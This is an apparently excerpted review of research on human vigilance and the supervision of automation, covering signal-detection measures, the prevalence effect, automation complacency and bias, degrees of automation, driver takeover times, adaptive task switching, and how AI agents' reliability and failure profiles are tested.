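Low false alarm rates make it hard to tell whether an observer has become less sensitive or has only adopted a stricter criterion. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while a stricter criterion lowers her detection rate from 90% to 75%. Her false alarm rate falls from 0.3% to 0.04%, but in a block of 75 non-signals she will usually make no false alarms either way. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers often replace a rate of zero with something like 1%. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.6 to 3.0, although her sensitivity has not changed.

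David Thomson and colleagues argued that this had happened in many modern experiments. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the two kinds of animal, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Critics objected that the argument ignored much of the earlier evidence.

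Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani later varied the strength of the signals to separate lapses from lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion. They found all three, and the stricter criterion accounted for most of the decline. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing set of results, they found evidence for lapses where there had been evidence for lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss lost sensitivity altogether. The stricter criterion is better established than lost sensitivity, but many studies cannot distinguish the two. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the theories, notes that researchers rely too heavily on detection rates and reaction times.

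### What makes the decline worse

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested two suspected causes of declining sensitivity. Participants listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came at 30 a minute.

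Judi See and colleagues (1995) found a less tidy pattern when they combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. The average loss of sensitivity was 0.71 on a standardised scale where zero means no loss. The loss was common even in slow tasks and in tasks that did not rely on memory. When people had to compare a sight or sound with a remembered one, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. But when all the information was present at once and the signal was a simple physical change, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss. Some of these losses may be artefacts of low false alarm rates, so Klein and Feltmate recommend repeating the classification with better methods.

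The National Academies Press review reports that people detect stronger signals better and more consistently over time. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through the watch increased detections for the rest of the session. People also miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. They perform worse when events come at irregular intervals, perhaps because they cannot rest their attention between events.

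The evidence on how the complexity of a display affects detection is contradictory. Harry Jerison found that the performance of people watching three displays declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours. Adams's participants still missed many signals, so a steady detection rate is not necessarily a good one.

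### Why people miss more over time

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Its supporters, including Joel Warm and William Helton, point out that performance often falls faster on harder tasks and that people report feeling stressed and tired afterwards. Rest also helps. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a watching task with complete rest for one group and a different watching task for another, while a third group continued without a break. They favoured rest over a change of task, which should have helped just as much if boredom with one display were the whole problem.

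Another explanation is that people have as much attention as before but give less of it to a dull task, and their minds wander. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which rewards or feedback improve performance without extra rest. Depletion could be consistent with better performance throughout the task, since people may try harder, but it is harder to reconcile with a smaller decline over time.

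Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested whether feedback reduces the decline in vigilance among 595 students. Characters flashed on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, and the students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks of 90 characters, but only half the students saw their accuracy for the block. Over nine minutes, sensitivity hardly changed in the feedback group, while in the group without feedback it fell on average by 0.60 times the standard deviation of individual students' changes.

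Part of that difference came from an early improvement in the feedback group. Between the second block and the fifth, sensitivity fell by 0.27 with feedback and 0.50 without. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, it fell by 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without. A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students scored higher on reasoning tests, and a further analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people with lower scores. However, the researchers turned to that explanation only after the experiment failed, and the setting had also changed. Their results count against depletion as the only cause, but it could still be one of several.

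The third explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are. Someone who expects a signal every minute will report many doubtful ones. After half an hour with few signals, she expects fewer and becomes stricter about what she reports. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. People began by reporting too many signals and gradually brought their reports closer to the true number. Experimenters may encourage this pattern because, as Teichner noted, the practice period usually contains many more signals than the watch that follows. Part of the decline would then be a sensible correction, though it still leads people to miss signals.

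### The prevalence effect

If people adjust to how rare signals are, rarity should cause them to miss signals even when they haven't been watching for long. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun found evidence for this in 1969. They showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report when one was larger than the rest. As the share of rows with a larger disk rose from 2% to 36%, both detections and false alarms increased.

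In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Each picture stayed on the screen until they answered, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

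Some of these misses may be hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But the effect also appears in clinical work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

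Because of this effect, reviewers miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose engineers reduce a machine's error rate from 10% to 1%, and its reviewer behaves like Wolfe's volunteers. Her detection rate falls from 84% to 70%. Undetected errors fall from 16 to 3 in every 1,000 outputs, which is roughly a fivefold improvement, though the engineers might have expected a tenfold one.

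The better machine is still much safer. In the earlier example, halving the machine's error rate let more errors through only if the monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to below 60%. Detection by Wolfe's volunteers fell 14 percentage points when targets became ten times rarer, so the prevalence effect alone would probably not cancel the benefit.

### Breaks, feedback and planted targets

Some of the oldest evidence for breaks comes from Mackworth, whose participants recovered their performance fully when they rested for half an hour between two half-hour sessions. Two people alternating every half hour might therefore miss about 16% of signals over two hours, compared with an average of 24% for one person. That would prevent about a third of the misses, but it requires a second person, and the frequent handovers could create new problems if operators need time to get a feel for the process,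 as Bainbridge reported. Helton and Russell's result also suggests that the person off duty should not spend the break watching another screen.

It is less clear how short a useful break can be. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, but the ten-second pauses in Robison's experiments did not prevent it. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* found that sensitivity in the ten minutes after a break was still lower than in the first ten minutes.

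An interruption can help even without rest. After an hour, some of Mackworth's participants received a telephone message urging them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. Others knew in advance to be especially alert at a certain point, but this had no effect. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Waiting for the call also made performance worse overall, so extra communication has a drawback.

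Robison and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier experiments in which feedback helped, though they also found four published cases in which it did not. Feedback is difficult to use at work because somebody has to know the right answer, and usually nobody can tell an operator that she has missed a silent failure.

Planting targets can help with this problem. In airport screening, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she found them. This gives her feedback and makes targets less rare. The National Academies Press review reports that people who trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep a more suitable criterion for reporting a target later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

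Suppose, as a rough example, that 10 bags in 1,000 contain a real weapon and the screener misses 30% of them. Constantly planting weapons, at a rate of 100 extra bags per 1,000, would bring the share of bags with weapons to 10%. If she responded as Wolfe's volunteers did, she would miss 1.6 real weapons instead of 3. But she would have 10% more bags to check and would probably raise more false alarms, so planting weapons in short bursts may be a better compromise.

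The planted targets also need to resemble the real ones. In clock experiments from the late 1950s and 1960s, artificial signals reduced the decline when they were similar to the real signal but gave no measurable improvement when they were very different. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would destroy trust in a machine, which seems avoidable if the operator learns immediately which failures were planted.

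### From students to skilled workers

Most participants in these experiments had little practice. Teichner complained that a typical study gave people a short introduction and one or two sessions, with little control over their motivation. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found no decline in performance among people who had practised a search for hundreds of trials, until it became automatic. But in a study that Robison and colleagues cite, soldiers who trained with feedback became better at finding improvised bombs, yet their performance still declined during a later test.

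The sessions also contain far more signals than many real watches. In Robison's experiments, one character in six was a target, and the shorter version lasted nine minutes. A night-shift operator may wait months for a serious fault. Researchers need enough signals and false alarms to calculate sensitivity, but designing the task to produce them can make it less like the job. Jerison once objected to a suggestion that experimenters induce more false alarms, because observers who rarely raised them were part of what he wanted to study.

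It is hard to say whether these differences make the decline larger or smaller in the laboratory than in real work. Experienced operators may recognise a fault more easily and care more about finding it, but their shifts are longer and the faults are rarer. They also have to act on what they notice, whereas Mackworth's participants only had to report it. People supervising a real machine can also develop automation complacency after seeing it make a long run of correct decisions, which the clock's observers never saw.

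## Experiments on people supervising automation

People who supervise a machine usually have other work to do, and they learn from experience how far they can rely on it. Mackworth's participants had no other work and no machine to supervise. Later experiments added both, mostly in simulations of flying, driving or process control.

### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, the participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel. A computer routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed at either a low or a high level for some participants and alternated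 between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability. This group included people whose routine was constantly poor. The prevalence effect can't easily explain why they did badly, because a poor routine leaves plenty of malfunctions to find. Perhaps people stop checking a machine whose reliability stays the same, but have a reason to check again when they see it get worse.

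When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Boredom therefore doesn't explain the result, since the people with the least to do did best. Those with three tasks had presumably moved their attention to tracking and fuel, where neglect has visible effects. Similarly, in a late-1980s simulation of air traffic control where monitoring was the main job, people with a computer aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft found the conflicts it missed about as efficiently as people without an aid.

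It can be sensible to check a reliable machine less often, so the word "complacency" may wrongly suggest a fault in the operator. If every glance at the engine gauges makes a pilot's tracking slightly worse, and the computer misses one malfunction a year, a glance every five minutes may be better than one every minute. A low detection rate alone cannot show that she looked too seldom, because that depends on how much each glance worsens her tracking and how much harm a missed malfunction does. The best evidence of a real mistake comes from the people whose automated routine was constantly poor, because they had the most to gain from checking.

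Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a 20-item questionnaire designed to measure potential for complacency. Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students, who then did the same three kinds of task in two 40-minute sessions. High scorers did worse at monitoring the automated system, but they also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had only trusted the machine too much, they should have had more attention left for tracking. Scores on the questionnaire also correlated at 0.71 with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore measure general absent-mindedness as much as trust in machines, and there is little evidence to support using it to choose who monitors automation.

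### Automation bias

A complacent operator doesn't check the machine's output, while an operator with automation bias may accept it even with the evidence in front of her. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two errors that can result from this bias. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, she follows the machine's wrong advice.

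In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the gauges. The group without the aid monitored better. People with the aid missed events it did not flag, and some followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and gauges they knew to be correct.

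The errors of commission are the more distinctive finding, because complacency could equally explain the omissions. Participants who made these errors followed the aid and did not use the better information they had. Following the aid would have been reasonable if they had no other information and it was right more often than they were.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Gawron reports experiments in which Victor Riley asked students to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could hand the sorting to a computer that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% did so in normal conditions, and 50% did when the workload was high. But the proportion did not fall after the computer failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Designers therefore cannot assume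 that people will stop using a machine when it starts making mistakes.

### Loss of situation awareness

A person who notices a failure still has to work out what to do about it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task. Participants chose a route with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Partway through, it failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

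People who had been working with more automation took longer to decide, and these delays were associated with lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris considered causes including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people read the computer's answer instead of working out a route themselves, and so understood the route less well.

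People who still took part in the decision lost less awareness than those who only watched. This gave designers a reason to prefer intermediate degrees of automation, in which the person and the machine share the work.

A later experiment complicated that advice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, compared many ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. While the computer worked, people performed best if it carried out the actions, but they then recovered poorly when it failed. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose what to do, presumably because people had more time to look around. Having the person and the computer think up options together was worse than leaving this to either one alone.

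### Degree of automation and performance after a failure

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined whether more automation leads to worse results when the machine fails. Christopher Wickens, a co-author, calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

The experiments measured different things, such as how fast people found a fault and how far a process drifted from its target, so Onnasch and her colleagues worked only with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, counting a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages or if it extended to a later stage. They then ranked the same conditions by results, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

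The measure of agreement between the two rankings was Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition has the higher result and disagrees if it has the lower one. With ties in the results but not in the degree of automation,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × untied pairs).

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Of the three pairs of degrees, two show better performance with more automation and one is tied, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. A value of 1 means every increase in automation raised the result, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

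The averages across experiments were as follows:

| Result measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.337 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | .291 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it stopped working, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Of the 16 experiments on normal performance, 12 found that automation helped and one found that it hurt. Of those on situation awareness, five found that automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found that automation improved it.

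The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. The p-values were about 0.03 for the harm after a breakdown and 0.05 for the loss of awareness. Two-sided tests would roughly double both, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The method discards the size of each effect, so a designer cannot tell from a τ of −.337 whether operators will need two more seconds to recover or two more minutes. It also counts non-significant differences as ties, which pulls the average towards zero when experiments are small, so the true pattern could be stronger than it appears in the table.

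The most useful result for allocating tasks came from six experiments. They compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also chose or carried out an action. The first kind might alert a plant operator that a valve is probably stuck, and the second might show her which other valve to close. Across the six experiments, the average τ was .68 for normal performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, and that they lose this awareness when the machine chooses for them. They advised designers who care about recovery to keep the operator at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

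The figure of −.90 is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by Onnasch, Dietrich Manzey and Juliane Reichenbach. The threshold is plausible and has some support, but other groups need to test it. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so choosing a medium degree is not a safe rule either.

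### Whether expert operators are different

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that any of these findings applied to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future mission. The remaining two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots on something close to their own work.

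These four experiments showed little sign of a consistent pattern. In the meta-analysis's rankings, more automation improved normal performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it. Only one, the study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. That is too little evidence to show that experts escape the trade-off, which had hardly been tested on them.

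*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Eight crews of three licensed operators tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning compared a manual version with three degrees of automation. In each of four scenarios, a valve stayed open when it should have closed, and the crew had to respond.

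The crews handled the fault about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not differ. Their measured situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the model, because the valve stuck while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well help them handle a stuck valve. The model predicts problems when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. The experiment also did not measure normal performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance after a failure.

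Endsley took up the dispute in 2024 and sided with Jamieson and Skraaning about the valve, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the equipment that the automation controls. A stuck valve is a realistic test for an operator, but an experiment in which the procedure system never skips a step can't show a company what happens when its own system does.

Endsley objected to the measure of situation awareness, as did Wickens and colleagues. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that the crew may have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, so the ratings could miss any confusion at the time of the fault. The crews also met a similar fault in all four scenarios, so they probably expected it after the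 first.

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its average were at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect. With more automation, the operators rated their own performance as worse in ways associated with being out of the loop, and this result was statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because measured performance had not changed. Such ratings can be wrong, but the operators were rating the problem in dispute.

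Endsley's evidence for the lumberjack effect also has weak points. She interprets three of the earlier experiments as leaning towards the effect, although none of the harms she points to was statistically significant. In the study of 20 air traffic controllers, for example, she reports that the aid significantly improved performance in normal situations. When the aid was unreliable, the controllers did better without it, but a difference that large would occur by chance 14% of the time. She also cites 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, more than half of which involved pilots who were out of the loop. These show that experienced people can lose track of an automated system, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out flights on which pilots with the same automation recovered.

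The student experiments can support a general warning that people who have handed over a decision may be slow to take it back, but not a prediction of how much slower a licensed operator would be. The nuclear experiment suggests that a skilled crew with a well-designed aid and no competing tasks can still handle a fault in the plant. It provides little evidence about how a crew would respond if the aid failed while they were busy with something else.

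Whether people have other tasks to do may explain some of the conflicting results. Endsley argues that automation can raise situation awareness at first by giving people more time to look around, but that they lose this advantage when other tasks take up that time. Likewise, in Parasuraman's flight simulation, detection suffered only when people also had to manage tracking and fuel. The nuclear crews had only a checklist to work through. Endsley also thinks that a display that makes clear what the automation is doing can reduce or remove the problem, and the nuclear crews may have had one.

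### Driving with partial automation

Drivers are the largest group of people who supervise a machine, and few of them have any training for it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them conducted on roads and 22 in simulators. The studies compared ordinary driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

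The researchers expected drivers to have a lower workload when the car did the driving, but found no overall difference. The average effect was 0.04 on a standardised scale where 0.2 is a small effect (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). The result depended somewhat on the measure. Reaction times to an extra signal suggested a slightly higher workload with automation, though slow reactions can also mean that a driver is underloaded. Drivers who had another task to do rated their workload lower with automation, but those without one did not.

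Drivers using automation looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel and other things. The overall difference was 0.51, a medium effect. The result held when Vasta and Biondi analysed the instrument panel and other areas separately, and they found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall difference was 0.28, but it came mainly from simulators. Three groups of simulator drivers showed a difference of 0.76, while seven groups on real roads showed one of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. People may take fewer risks when they can actually crash or when someone is watching, and in almost all the studies an experimenter was in the vehicle. Some road studies found a change only over time or with experience. In one, drivers handled their phones more when using automation,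 but only in the later part of the study.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve boredom. That seems at odds with their finding that workload was the same, unless the drivers had already raised their workload by finding something else to do. Studies that measure workload and glances in the same people from minute to minute could test this.

Long glances away from the road are more dangerous than short ones. US government guidelines for in-car devices treat a task as too distracting if it needs single glances of more than two seconds or more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. The San Antonio Ford was designed to give its first alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds.

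Drivers who keep their eyes on the road can still miss hazards. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people watching for hazards that the automation might not handle became less vigilant over time. They did worse when hazards were harder to predict or there were more vehicles to check, and they found the monitoring stressful and demanding.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the car asks the driver to take control, or the hazard appears, until the driver first steers or brakes. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers. The average takeover time was just under three seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from less than a second to nearly 20. At the speed of the San Antonio Ford, a car travels about 100 metres in three seconds.

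Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task they had to look at. They also took longer if the request to take over was only visual, or if there was no request, than if they heard a sound or felt a vibration. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

Because of this practice effect, many experiments overstate how quickly drivers would take over in real life. A driver who has taken over three times in the past hour is more likely to expect another takeover than one whose car has driven itself on the same commute for six months.

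The average can also mislead a designer because times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. If takeovers in some condition average three seconds, a warning three seconds before the hazard will be too late for many drivers. A designer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take, say the slowest one in 100, but a typical experiment has too few participants to measure that.

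A driver may brake by reflex before she has seen what is in the next lane, so a takeover isn't complete at the first movement of the wheel or brake. In studies that measured both situation awareness and takeover time, people with better awareness took over faster, which fits Endsley and Kiris's finding about decision times. Designers may therefore save more time by keeping the driver aware of the traffic than by making the alarm louder.

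An alarm helps only with failures that the car can detect. Neither the Uber vehicle in Tempe nor the Ford in San Antonio prompted its driver to take over. Without an alarm, the driver must first notice the failure, and most takeover experiments don't include the time this takes. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment took far longer to notice that a vehicle needed attention than to start attending to it once they knew.

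### Handing tasks back and forth

If people lose touch with a task because a machine always does it, one remedy is to give it back to them now and then. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. The system shifts tasks between the operator and the machine during the work. For example, it might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and return it when she is idle or has stopped checking the machine's work.

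*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) explains why an automated task would be returned to the operator. Operators cannot forget a task once a machine does it, because it becomes one more thing to monitor. The paper credits this point to a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, which used the same kind of flight simulation as the complacency study. Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engines.

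Halfway through the second session, one group took over engine monitoring from the computer for ten minutes, then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the computer's failures took over. For everyone else, the computer monitored the engines throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the computer resumed monitoring, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

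The benefit was about the same whether everyone took over at a fixed time or only the people who needed to did. A fixed schedule is far easier to build than a system that judges each operator's performance, especially when failures are rare, because the system then has few chances to check whether the operator catches them. But the experiment did not show how long the improvement lasts, and the participants had already spent 40 minutes missing failures.

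Kaber and Endsley looked for the best way to combine such switching with different degrees of automation. In Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people ran a simulated control task while also watching a gauge. The simulation switched between manual control and one of five degrees of automation, and the share of time spent in each varied. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) describes results for automation that was on 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

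Low degrees of automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate degrees gave better situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. How well people watched the gauge depended more on the share of time under automation. They watched it better when the computer did the main task for longer, because they had more attention to spare. However, the degree of automation that was best for the main task did not do best with the longest periods of automation. A designer may therefore have to choose among an alert operator, a good result and a light workload.

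Other researchers have tried to switch tasks according to the operator's physical state. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell trained a program to recognise high workload from signals such as brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. It then gave people extra help with a simulated mission involving uncrewed aircraft. Performance improved, and it improved more when the program used each person's own limits than when it used the group average. The program therefore has to be trained for each operator, which takes time, and the operator has to wear sensors while working.

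In Vasta and Biondi's results, physiological measures, ratings and reaction times often gave conflicting indications of whether drivers had a high workload, and a slow reaction could mean either overload or underload. A system that mistook one for the other would take work away from someone already losing interest, or give more to someone who could not cope.

Whenever a task switches between the operator and the computer, the operator has to notice the change, and if she is getting the task back, she also has to find out what state it is in. If the computer takes over because she is overloaded, she may be too busy to notice. She might then keep doing the task herself and work against the computer, or later assume that the computer still has the task when it has handed it back. Scheduling the switch for a quiet moment avoids most of this confusion, but it doesn't help when workload rises suddenly.

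## Tests of how machines and AI systems degrade

The dispute over the nuclear experiment was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as an automation failure when the computer handling the emergency keeps working. Anyone testing a machine has to answer the same question to decide which breakdowns to test. In 2023, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson answered it with a taxonomy of failures, which van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Framing Automation and Human Error*.

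An elementary automation failure is the breakdown of a single component, such as a motor that stops. A systemic automation failure comes from how equipment, logic or functions affect one another. Skraaning and Jamieson also included breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when automation is too complex for its operators to follow. They put human and organisational slips, such as inadequate training, in a separate group and did not count them as problems caused by automation.

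The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of a systemic failure. Its MCAS program pushes the nose down when the aircraft is close to a stall. The original version acted when the wing's angle to the oncoming air was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time for as long as those conditions held. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, a faulty sensor reported a high angle and MCAS responded as Boeing had designed it to, so a test of the program with correct readings would have found nothing wrong.

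Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to sort failures by how they come about. In what they call a design-induced failure, the automation follows its programming but works against what its designers or operators wanted, often because the designers did not foresee the circumstances. In a coordination failure, the person and the automation may be using different information, or the automation may change modes without the person noticing. Several automated functions can also interfere with each other. For example, before a fatal Turkish Airlines crash, the automatic throttle reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot continued the approach.

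Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, objects that it is often unclear where a failure belongs in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. If operators don't understand a machine, the failure might be classified as a training problem, but a poor interface may have stopped them learning on the job. If several hospital monitors each work properly but together produce so many alarms that nurses miss the important ones, the hospital may be at fault for not testing the combination. Chiou would let one failure carry several labels, partly so that everyone responsible for a piece of it has to meet and fix it. She doubts that the taxonomy will help prevent failures directly, but thinks it could give testers a useful list of hazards to look for.

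Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects to leaving out human slips, because the design or training may have given people the wrong idea of what the machine does. She also describes an experiment in which the type of failure changed how people responded. Two people and a colleague posing as an AI teammate had to take photographs with a simulated drone. When a display failed, the people passed each other the missing information. When the "AI" failed to understand them, they kept repeating the request or gave up on the target, and some assumed the mistake was their own.

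These objections are persuasive against a system for assigning blame, but they matter less to a tester, who mainly needs to know that testing each component separately will miss many failures.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A failure profile describes how often a machine fails, under which conditions and in what ways. Most tests of AI systems instead report the average share of tasks completed, which can hide large differences between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A manager who relied on the 46% figure might keep the checks for people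 and give the agents coding work that they usually fail.

Even within one kind of task, an average does not show whether a machine fails on the same cases every time or whether its failures are harmless. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a broader set of measures from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and handled 26 simulated requests from airline customers from another benchmark, τ-bench.

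The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

The overall reliability score is an average, so a designer should look at its parts. Rabanser and colleagues left the harm from rule violations out of the score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average. On the airline tasks, newer models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

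### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a machine receives in use and those in its training data, can lower accuracy without any change in the machine. Suppose a program reads 98% of scans correctly from a hospital's old scanner but only 80% from a new scanner that was rare in its training data. If 2% of the test scans come from the new scanner, the program scores 97.6%. If the hospital later takes half its scans on the new scanner, accuracy falls to 89%. A tester can predict that fall from separate results for each scanner, but not from the average alone.

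Small changes in wording can make an AI agent less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, much as one customer might ask to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the latest ones were generally only modestly better. The same models performed well when tools broke, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps developers train agents to retry a failed tool, whereas a reworded request gives the agent no sign that anything is unusual.

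A larger shift happens when the world changes after training ends. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models decline questions they cannot answer properly, including some about events after their training data ended. As models got better at answering questions correctly, they became worse at declining the ones about these later events. A user who saw only the rising accuracy would probably trust the model more on such questions, when she should trust it less.

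### Degraded sensors and tools

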